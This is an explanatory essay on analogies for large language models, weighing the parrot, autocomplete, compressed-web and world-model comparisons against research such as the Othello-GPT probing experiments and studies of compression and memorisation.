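# Analogies for large language models, and what each gets right and wrong

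## What does a language model do, and how can an analogy for it be tested?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Companies have built products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Few people can picture the computation, so writers compare it to something familiar: a parrot, a compressed file, a simulator, an actor, a physical system of many small parts, a library, a market. Some of these analogies contradict one another, while others only seem to because they describe different parts of the system. Experiments have begun to test whether the choice of analogy changes what readers expect of a model.

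People most readily compare a language model to a human speaker. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the main reason to look for other analogies, which is that these systems often behave like people but work very differently internally. The intuitions that serve people well with each other can therefore lead them to credit a model with abilities it lacks.

### Predicting the next token

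A language model handles text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before training, the developers derive a fixed list of tokens, the vocabulary, from a large collection of text. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into tokens and back, always in the same way (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). The vocabulary also includes a few special markers, such as one for the end of a text.

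Predicting text from what precedes it is much older than the chatbot. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) traces the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who produced imitation English by hand in the 1940s. He took a word, read through a book until he found it, wrote down the word that followed, and repeated the process with that new word. The result reflects how often one English word follows another, but it soon stops making sense because each word depends only on the one before it. Counting longer sequences helps little, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five, and nearly all of them appear in no library. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) names this rapid growth in possible sequences as a drawback of the counting models that came before neural networks. A neural network computes probabilities from a very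 large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which lets it give sensible estimates even for sequences that nobody has written before.

The network returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It does not return a word, though people commonly describe it that way, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) notes. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the tokens of a text, these next-token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole:

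p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". To use invented numbers, suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.02 as the first token and, after "good", gives "morning" a probability of 0.3 and "luck" 0.1. Then p("good morning") = 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 and p("good luck") = 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so "good morning" is three times as likely as "good luck" under the model. A model that supplies the factors on the right of the formula assigns a probability to any string of tokens. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point formally.

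To produce text, a second, much simpler program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the lengthened text back into the network. It repeats this until it draws the token that marks the end. With the numbers above, "luck" would follow "good" one time in ten. Each drawn token becomes part of the input, just like the words the user typed, and changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two runs from the same opening can produce very different texts.

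The weights start out as random numbers. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, Barak (2023) uses the published formula for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to calculate a loss of 1.97 for the version with 13 billion parameters and 1.73 for the one with 175 billion. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 14% and 17.7% for the correct token.

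What a network learns is different from what its training rewards. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a model trained this way picks up features of sentences, such as whether a word is serving as a noun or a verb, or which other words help settle what a pronoun refers to. These features improve its predictions. The phrase "it predicts the next token" correctly describes the training goal and the form of the output, but it doesn't explain how the network turns input into output. Much of the disagreement over analogies is about that process.

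### What post-training adds

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. An answer is only one possible continuation of a question. Shanahan observes that a question followed directly by its answer, with nothing to mark two speakers, may not be a very likely sequence in print. Later training, called post-training, makes helpful replies the likely continuation.

In one method, imitation, people write examples of good replies, and next-token training continues on those examples. Developers also ask people which of several replies they prefer, and adjust the weights to make replies of the preferred kind more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A program can replace the human judge where it can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or code that must pass tests. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) describes this as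 replacing noisy preferences with a signal that a computer can verify, and credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, with showing that such rewards can bring out elaborate reasoning without an imitation stage.

To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request for a web page or a calculation. The surrounding software carries it out and pastes the result into the text, and the loop resumes. According to *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), earlier systems learned to do this largely from worked examples. The newer approach, which the paper applies to office software, rewards the model when an automatic checker finds that it made the right requests, with the right details, in the right order.

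A post-trained model runs in the same loop, returning probabilities from which a program draws tokens, but the probabilities mean something different. In a base model, they estimate how similar text tends to continue. After training by reward, they also favour continuations that earned reward, whether or not anyone writes that way. Shanahan held in 2022 that his description, a model of the statistics of human language, survives such fine-tuning. It still describes the mechanics, but it becomes a weaker account of where the probabilities come from as reward makes up more of the training. This matters for any analogy that relies on the model's likeness to human writing.

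Public figures on how much of the training consists of reward are patchy and come mostly from interested parties. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, reports that post-training used more computing power than pre-training the underlying model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the computing power went into "additional training and RL" on top of an open model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, which could include more next-token training. Both are specialised coding models, and a firm that starts from somebody else's base model will naturally put its own effort into the later stages. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large laboratories, reports that most of its work now serves reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). *RL Environments and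 RL for Science*, from SemiAnalysis, an outside analyst firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so that eighteen months of progress came from post-training alone.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study, gives a smaller number. It found that the best share of a fixed computing budget to spend on reinforcement learning, rather than pre-training, rose from about 20% for models of 50 million parameters to about 28% for models of 680 million. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the trend can't reliably predict the share for a frontier system, but its direction agrees with what the companies report. The assistants people use in 2026 differ greatly from base models, while several of the best-known analogies date from when the difference was small.

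### Four things under one name

People use "language model" to mean several things, which Shanahan (2024) distinguishes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He wrote the note because readers had taken his earlier paper to mean that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor, a view he rejects. In the strict sense, he says, the model is only the function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. That system has an inner loop that draws the tokens of a reply, an outer loop that alternates between the user's turns and the system's, and any cameras, search tools or robot arms the builders attach. To judge analogies, we need separate names for four things.

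The trained weights are a file of numbers that stays the same from one conversation to the next. The sampling process is the running of the loop, which takes time, involves chance and produces a particular text. The character is whoever appears to be speaking in that text. Shanahan's 2022 paper describes one way to create a character. Before the user's question, the software inserts a hidden passage announcing a conversation between a human and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", with a couple of sample questions and correct answers. The result looks like a script, and the network continues it with BOT's next line. In a modern assistant, much of the character comes from post-training rather than from such a passage. The deployed product is the whole service, including the weights, loop, hidden instructions, tools, filters and user interface. Engineers call the software that runs a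 model on a task a harness.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question with "Burundi is south of Rwanda." The weights make "Burundi" a probable token after such a question. The sampling process drew that token, and might have drawn another on a different run. BOT asserts the sentence, in the way that a character in a play asserts things. The product may have consulted a map first. A statement can be true of one of these four and false of another. For example, a product with a search tool can look up today's weather, which can't be found from the weights alone. Shanahan accepts that the weights encode knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but thinks it misleading to say that they believe anything. He grows steadily less cautious about the word "belief" as a system gains ways of checking its words against the world. His example is a pot that may or may not be full of water, which a text-only chatbot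 cannot inspect.

### How an analogy carries knowledge across

The standard account of analogy in cognitive science is Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). It describes any subject as a set of objects, their attributes, and the relations between them. For example, "the sun is yellow" gives an attribute, and "the planet revolves around the sun" gives a relation. An analogy applies the relations of a familiar subject, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. (Gentner calls the source the "base", which could be confused with base models.) On her account, people discard the attributes, try to keep the relations, and prefer relations that are connected in a system over isolated ones.

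Gentner's main example is the comparison of the atom with the solar system. People conclude from it that the nucleus attracts the electron, that the nucleus has the greater mass, and that the electron revolves around it, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Nor do they conclude that the nucleus is hotter than the electron, although "hotter than" is as much a relation as "more massive than". Mass carries over because it belongs to a connected system of relations. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet, whereas a change of temperature would not affect the orbits. Gentner calls the preference for connected relations systematicity. The number of resemblances matters little. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, and the fact that both tend to be cylindrical does not strengthen the comparison.

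Once people have matched part of the source's structure to the target, they draw "candidate inferences" by projecting onto the target whatever is connected to that part in the source but has no counterpart yet. These inferences can be useful, but *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) stresses that they are not guaranteed to be true. They must fit the mapping consistently, they must not contradict what people already know about the target, and, where there is a goal, they should bear on it. An earlier abstract, *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (Gentner, 1980), notes that water waves helped people to reason about light, while life processes such as putrefaction misled them about chemistry.

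People are also not very good at finding the right source for an analogy. Gentner reports a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue a point by analogy, and a popular film they had seen offered a fitting parallel. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% used it, compared with 30% when the surface details differed. A chatbot's replies resemble human conversation on the surface, which may be part of why people think of the human comparison first and have to search for better ones.

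In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the properties in an analogy by whether they are known to be shared, known to differ, or not yet settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates her scheme by comparing a gas to billiard balls. Mass belongs to the positive analogy because balls and molecules both have it, while colour belongs to the negative analogy because molecules have none. The neutral analogy contains the unsettled properties, such as whether molecules scatter off each other in the same way balls do. Research happens in the neutral analogy, because those properties can still be tested. The answer can depend on the case. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its neutral parts turned out negative when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one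 electron.

An analogy can be unsound even when the similarities it rests on are real. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets circle the sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they should have inhabitants. The similarities were correct, but he had no reason to think that orbits, moons and rotation bring life about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which discusses the case, adds that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid inference by analogy. It also warns that a poor analogy can become entrenched when researchers start to produce data that conform to it.

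### The test

With no general rule to be had, the sensible course is to take comparisons one at a time and make each of them specific. Barak recommends giving up "AI is like X" in favour of "this aspect of AI is like X". Together with Gentner's relations and Hesse's three-way sorting, that advice comes down to four questions:

1. Which of the four things does the analogy describe: the trained weights, the sampling process, the character or the deployed product?
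2. Which relations carry over from the source, and do they belong together?
3. What does the analogy predict that somebody could check?
4. Which false inference does it invite?

People often call chatbots a grander version of the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. The comparison describes the sampling process. In both cases, the text so far determines how the possible next words are ranked, and the word that is added helps determine the next ranking. One difference is that a person chooses the word on a phone, while a chatbot selects it by a random draw. If the analogy holds, an early wrong word will tend to lead to later words that fit the error. Anyone can test this by planting an error in a half-finished answer and letting the chatbot continue.

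The phone keyboard analogy leads to false inferences where the keyboard has features that a chatbot doesn't share. A simple keyboard program uses the last few words to suggest what people usually type next, so the analogy suggests that a chatbot can only produce the most common phrase. That was already doubtful for base models, which use a very long stretch of preceding text, and it is wrong for models whose developers have rewarded correct solutions over common ones. The analogy also suggests that a chatbot can't check an answer before showing it. This inference is about the deployed product, which the analogy doesn't cover, and it is false for any product that runs code or looks something up before it replies.

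## Is a language model a parrot?

The phone keyboard comparison concerns only how a system picks the next word. The parrot comparison adds a claim about meaning. A parrot can say "good morning" at midnight because it learned the sounds from people who meant something by them and repeats them without the meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the comparison its usual form. It describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely the forms are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance, as drawing tokens does.

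This description makes two claims that call for different evidence. The first is that a model stitches together sequences it has observed. Researchers can check this by examining a network's internal workings, or by giving it sequences that were not in its training data. The second, that the process makes no reference to meaning, depends on what meaning is. Just before the description, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" lists what it says is missing: communicative intent (something the speaker wants to get across), a model of the world, and a model of the reader's state of mind. A system could have one of these without the others. For example, a chess program keeps track of a board but doesn't intend to communicate anything.

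"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that when people read, they form a picture of the writer and of what the writer meant, even if they know nothing about the writer. They do the same with text from a machine. In the paper's example, GPT-3 writes about a Russian mercenary group and supplies a biography of its leader, with dates, ranks and postings that read as though somebody had looked them up. On this view, the coherence comes partly from the reader, so fluent text is poor evidence that the machine understood or meant anything.

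### The octopus

The claim about meaning comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day the octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

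Small talk goes well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B what he thinks. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B replied with praise. So the octopus sends praise, and A is satisfied. Later a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't connect the words to sticks or bears, so it has no useful answer.

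Underneath the story is an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. In the full sense, it pairs an expression with the intents that a speaker can use it to convey, and to understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it.
2. The training data of a language model consists only of expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to work out what they are paired with.
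4. A system trained only in this way therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Meaning can be written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent. Training supplies many expressions but no intents. The octopus in the story is intelligent because the argument is about the data, and a cleverer learner with the same data would be no better off.

Bender and Koller give two shorter examples of the gap in the data. In one, someone trains a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without including what any program does when it runs, then asks the model to run one. In the other, someone trains a model on a large amount of English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, because nothing in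 the training data linked code to its results or words to pictures. In their view, ordinary text leaves out the same kind of link.

### How far the argument reaches

The premise about training data no longer fits most of the models that people use. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and they exempt systems also trained on data that describes how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also discuss the objection to the Java example that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

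Reward training on code supplies something very similar. It adds the missing link between a program and its behaviour, since the reward depends on what the model's program does when it runs. The case is less clear for conversation. People's ratings of replies carry some information about their intent, but we can't tell from the octopus argument how much a model can learn from these ratings.

The premise that expressions alone contain too little information is harder to assess. Some of the structure in text comes from the world it describes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Abdou and others which found that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, represents colours in a way that corresponds geometrically to a standard three-dimensional colour space. A model can therefore learn from text how colours relate to one another. But these relations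 alone don't show which colour belongs to a ripe tomato in front of a camera, and the octopus lacks this kind of connection between words and the world.

Bender and Koller themselves raise a similar difficulty about machine translation. Researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentence paired with its translation. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever became as accurate as those trained on paired sentences, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They also suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding. That reply is risky for their position, because if every success can be explained by saying the task didn't need meaning, no performance could count against the argument, and it would become a decision about how to use the word "understand".

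They did, however, make a testable prediction that the language of a system trained only on form will eventually diverge from that of someone who means what they say. When they tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current assistant will readily suggest ways to use the sticks. That doesn't refute the argument, since an assistant with post-training no longer counts as a system trained only on form, but it does mean that a bad answer to a practical question is no longer a typical sign that a system lacks meaning.

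### What Bender takes the phrase to cover

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, still defends both papers. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she makes the octopus argument much as before, saying that an intelligent learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. She told WHYY, in *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, that the parrot is a vivid way to express the idea that these systems do not understand.

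Her summary of the 2021 paper in the lecture is mostly about the risks of ever larger language models and what could reduce them. The risks she lists include environmental damage, the cost of taking part in research, huge datasets that nobody has properly documented, and machine-written text that reproduces oppression or misleads people. In an interview article on the metaphor's history, Bender, Costello and colleagues likewise describe its source as a paper on the harms of large language models. Showing that a model represents a game board therefore answers only a few sentences of the paper.

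The phrase "stochastic parrot" also doesn't apply to all AI. Bender separates systems that generate text from models of protein folding, which she says biologists have found useful and which rest on carefully built datasets. She doesn't accept the phrase as a description of people either. One of her slides contains only the question "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?", and the next defines dehumanization. The order suggests that she regards the question as an example of dehumanization.

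She sets people apart because, in her account, meaning doesn't lie in the text at all. In her example, a person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person replies "Yes". When the first concludes that the other recommends the umbrella, the other says, "I didn't say that." Both know what "yes" means in English, but they disagree about what the second speaker committed herself to, which they can only settle between them. A language model trained on the transcript receives their words but takes no part in settling the disagreement.

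This is a demanding idea of meaning, and it makes the claim about communicative intent hard to test from a model's output. The claim that models stitch together observed sequences is much easier to test, and so is the related popular claim that they are autocomplete.

### Autocomplete

People who call a chatbot "glorified autocomplete" usually mean that it only predicts the next word. This is a weaker claim than calling it a parrot, since it leaves open whether the system has access to meaning. It correctly describes the training goal, but very different mechanisms can meet that goal.

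A program could complete "37 + 58 =" by recalling the answer from its training data, guessing from similar-looking sums, or adding. If the test contains only sums from the training data, a program that memorized them and a program that adds will both score perfectly. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test sums that were not in the data or look at how the program computes its answer.

The early evidence favoured the sceptics. Bender and Koller describe two 2019 studies of BERT, which had done surprisingly well on tests meant to require reasoning. Niven and Kao took a test of argument comprehension and added versions of its questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. BERT's score fell to chance. McCoy and others found that BERT relied on shared words and phrases to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It did significantly worse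 than chance on new items where that shortcut gave the wrong answer.

These results show that a high score may come from a shortcut, but not that prediction teaches only shortcuts. BERT is also small and old by 2026 standards. To find out what prediction can teach, researchers needed text produced by a process they knew exactly.

### A network trained on Othello moves

Li and colleagues chose the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of every disc. A list of moves doesn't give this directly, because a disc that Black placed on the fifth move may have changed colour several times by the thirtieth.

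The researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. Its only task was to predict the next token. One version trained on games from human championships, about 140,000 in all, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

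They then gave each version games it hadn't trained on and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on 20 million games, leaving out every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. When they tested the network on games from the missing quarter, its error rate was only 0.02%. None of those sequences had been in its training data, so it can't have been recalling them.

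Bender and Koller considered whether the octopus could keep up the deception with enough data, and answered that it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. The researchers' network, Othello-GPT, shows that a learner with access only to form can instead learn a procedure that correctly continues sequences it has never encountered.

### Finding the board inside the network

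To find out what the procedure was, Li and colleagues looked for the state of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They trained small separate programs, called probes, to determine from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always outputs "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time.

They tried a simple probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, and a more flexible one, which is a small neural network. For comparison, they also probed a network with random weights. The table gives each probe's lowest error across layers and the rate of illegal moves.

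| Network | Illegal moves | Simple probe, error | Flexible probe, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The network with random weights helps check whether a flexible probe is computing the board from traces of the moves in the activations. If it were, we would learn little about the network from the probe's success. But with random weights, the flexible probe did barely better than the simple one. Most of the information it extracted from the trained networks must therefore have come from training.

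*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed why the simple probe failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and a weighted sum meant to detect black will keep getting it wrong. A simple probe meant to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" can read the board accurately.

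### Does the network use the board?

A fact can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output. To test whether the network used its board representation, Li and colleagues paused the computation partway through, adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and then let the computation continue. If the network uses the representation to predict legal moves, its predictions should fit the altered board rather than the original one.

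They ran 1,000 such tests on positions that can occur in a real game. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Every illegal move included takes the place of a legal one, so any case with a mistake has at least two errors, and at most 6% of the cases contained a mistake.

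Another 1,000 tests used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06, so the network still predicted the moves that the rules allow on those boards. These cases are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the network stitches together sequences it has observed, because no game in any training set could have led to such a board.

Later work simplified the intervention. The 2023 analysis of "mine" and "yours" controlled the network's predictions by adding and subtracting vectors, which reduces the concern that a complicated adjustment disturbs the network in some unknown way. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) repeated the simple probes and steered the network almost perfectly to moves that were legal on the edited board.

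These experiments establish that the board representation influences the output, but not that the output depends on it alone. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer, the next layer tended to restore the original colour, apparently by drawing on other information about the moves. They had to repeat the change at several consecutive layers to make it last. The 2023 analysis also found hints that the network may have more than one way of predicting legal moves near the end of a game.

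Researchers also disagree about how the network works out the board. Those who examined its individual units in 2024 suspected that it uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This rule applies only at that spot, and it is sometimes wrong, but later layers then correct it. A person would apply one rule for trapping discs everywhere on the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a general rule like this.

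Whether such a collection of heuristics counts as a "world model" depends on the definition. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. The board inside Othello-GPT comes close to this, even if the network computes it with a patchwork of rules. The heuristics matter more for predicting how the network will behave when conditions change, because a patchwork may fail in rare positions that none of its rules handle well, while a program that applied one general rule would make no errors.

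### From a board game to language

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that a network trained only to predict the next token has no model of what the tokens are about. It is much weaker evidence about language models in particular. The moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, so they contain all the information a network needs to reconstruct it. Text seldom determines the facts it describes. The sentence "The pot is full" looks the same whether or not there is any water in the pot. Li and colleagues left the extension to natural language for later research.

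Bender and Koller could also reply that the board is a hidden structure that explains the order of the moves, but is not their meaning. They already allow that a system might learn hidden structure in language from form alone, such as the grammatical relations between words, and they don't count that structure as meaning. The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot, because "haphazardly stitching together" is a poor description of a system that works out the hidden state behind a sequence and uses it to continue new kinds of sequences.

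A model that correctly solves a previously unsolved mathematical problem also refutes the claim that models can only return what people have already written, word for word or otherwise, because the proof can't have been in the training data. Defenders of the parrot analogy may answer that the proof still recombines familiar steps, but so does nearly every proof by a human mathematician. If recombination can produce new theorems, describing a model's work as "only" recombination doesn't establish a limit on what it can do.

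Such a proof doesn't answer the point about communicative intent. Its validity doesn't depend on its source, and a program can check it whether or not anyone meant to communicate it. Othello-GPT doesn't answer the point either, because a model can track a board without addressing anyone.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest that one way to tell whether real intent lies behind a text is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Researchers can't answer that question with probes, because it concerns the deployed product. Bender and colleagues describe the case of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's translation software turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, which nobody had meant, and Israeli police arrested him.

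## Is it a compressed copy of the web?

Another well-known comparison is about how much of the training text survives in a model's weights. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) describes ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of all the text online. His essay appeared in the *New Yorker* when the chatbot was still new.

A JPEG is a picture file that saves space by discarding detail. This is lossy compression, so a program opening the file can rebuild only an approximation of the original. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, restores the original exactly. People use it for text and computer programs, where a single wrong character can matter a lot.

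Chiang begins with a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms, labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine stored a single image for regions of the page that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as a match. The copied numbers were sharp, so readers had no smudge to alert them to the error.

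He then asks readers to imagine they are about to lose the internet and can store only a hundredth of its text. They write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead of the words. They can no longer look up an exact quotation, but they can ask a question and get the gist. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this, and that this is why it paraphrases.

He explains its errors in the same way. An image program restores a lost pixel by averaging the pixels nearby, which is called interpolation. He thinks ChatGPT does something similar when it describes losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. When the missing material is a fact, the result is a plausible invention, like the wrong labels on the floor plan. He calls these inventions compression artefacts, and says that if 99% of a text is discarded, much of the reconstruction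 should be expected to be made up.

### The exact sense in which prediction is compression

Language models are also connected to compression in a precise way, different from the one in Chiang's essay. A program that predicts text well can compress it without losing anything, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. If the model assigns a token probability p, the ideal code for it is −log₂ p bits (binary digits) long.

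Suppose a text consists of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. They cost 1, 2 and 4 bits, or 7 bits in total. Without any predictions, a code for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens has to treat them all alike. Since 65,536 is 2¹⁶, each token costs 16 bits and the text costs 48. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the general formula for a text of n tokens:

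code length ≈ −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the training loss summed over the text instead of averaged, apart from the base of the logarithm. The largest GPT-3 model's loss of 1.73 corresponds to about 2.5 bits per token. Training that lowers the loss therefore shortens the code. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats learning to predict and learning to compress as the same task.

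The usual way to produce codes of this length is arithmetic coding. The encoder divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token in the vocabulary, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the segment for the token that comes first, divides that segment according to the model's probabilities for the second token, and so on. After the three tokens in the example, the remaining segment is 1/128 wide, and a number with about seven binary digits is enough to identify it. The encoder sends only this number. A receiver with the same model divides the line in the same way, finds the segment that contains the number, writes down its token and repeats the process within that segment. Rounding adds fewer than two bits to the whole message, however long it is, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023).

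In arithmetic coding, the compressed file is a number, and the model is part of the program that creates and decodes it, whereas Chiang's essay describes the model itself as the compressed file. The mathematics of prediction supports the first description exactly, but we can't use it to work out how much of the training text anyone could recover from the weights.

Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how well language models compress three one-gigabyte datasets: Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The models compressed the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the conventional programs in the table could use the whole file at once. The figures are compressed size as a share of the original, excluding the size of the model.

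| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (for sound) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, did better still on images (43.4%) and speech (16.4%). Memory may partly explain the text result, because the test used a 2006 copy of Wikipedia and Llama 2 had probably trained on many of the same articles. It is a poor explanation for the image and speech results. Both large models had trained mainly on text, and their weights stayed fixed during the test, so they must have picked up the patterns in each piece of image or sound as they read it, which a stored copy of the web wouldn't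 help them do. The small network, which had trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

The ranking changes completely when the network counts as part of the compressed file. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, so the compressed Wikipedia text is 1,409% of its original size. A network this large saves space only when it compresses a much larger body of text.

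### How much of the text is still there?

To measure how much a network stores, researchers have to separate what it has memorised from what it can work out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing code lengths. It counts how many fewer bits are needed to encode a text when the trained model is available than with a reference model that captures only the general patterns in that kind of data. The difference is how much the trained model has memorised about that particular text.

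Researchers first trained small GPT-style networks on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. As they added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83. Networks trained on ordinary text also memorised until they were full, but then they began to store less about individual texts and to rely more on general patterns.

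Other set-ups give figures lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran random-data experiments modelled on those of Morris and colleagues and found about 0.8 bits per parameter in its own family of networks. Capacity evidently depends on the network, the training and the kind of data.

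Even the highest of these estimates rules out a full copy. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. GPT-3's loss suggests that exact storage takes roughly 2.5 bits per token. At that rate, the model could store less than 0.1% of its training text word for word, even if it used its whole capacity to do so. This calculation applies a result from small networks to a much larger one, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand for a complete copy to fit.

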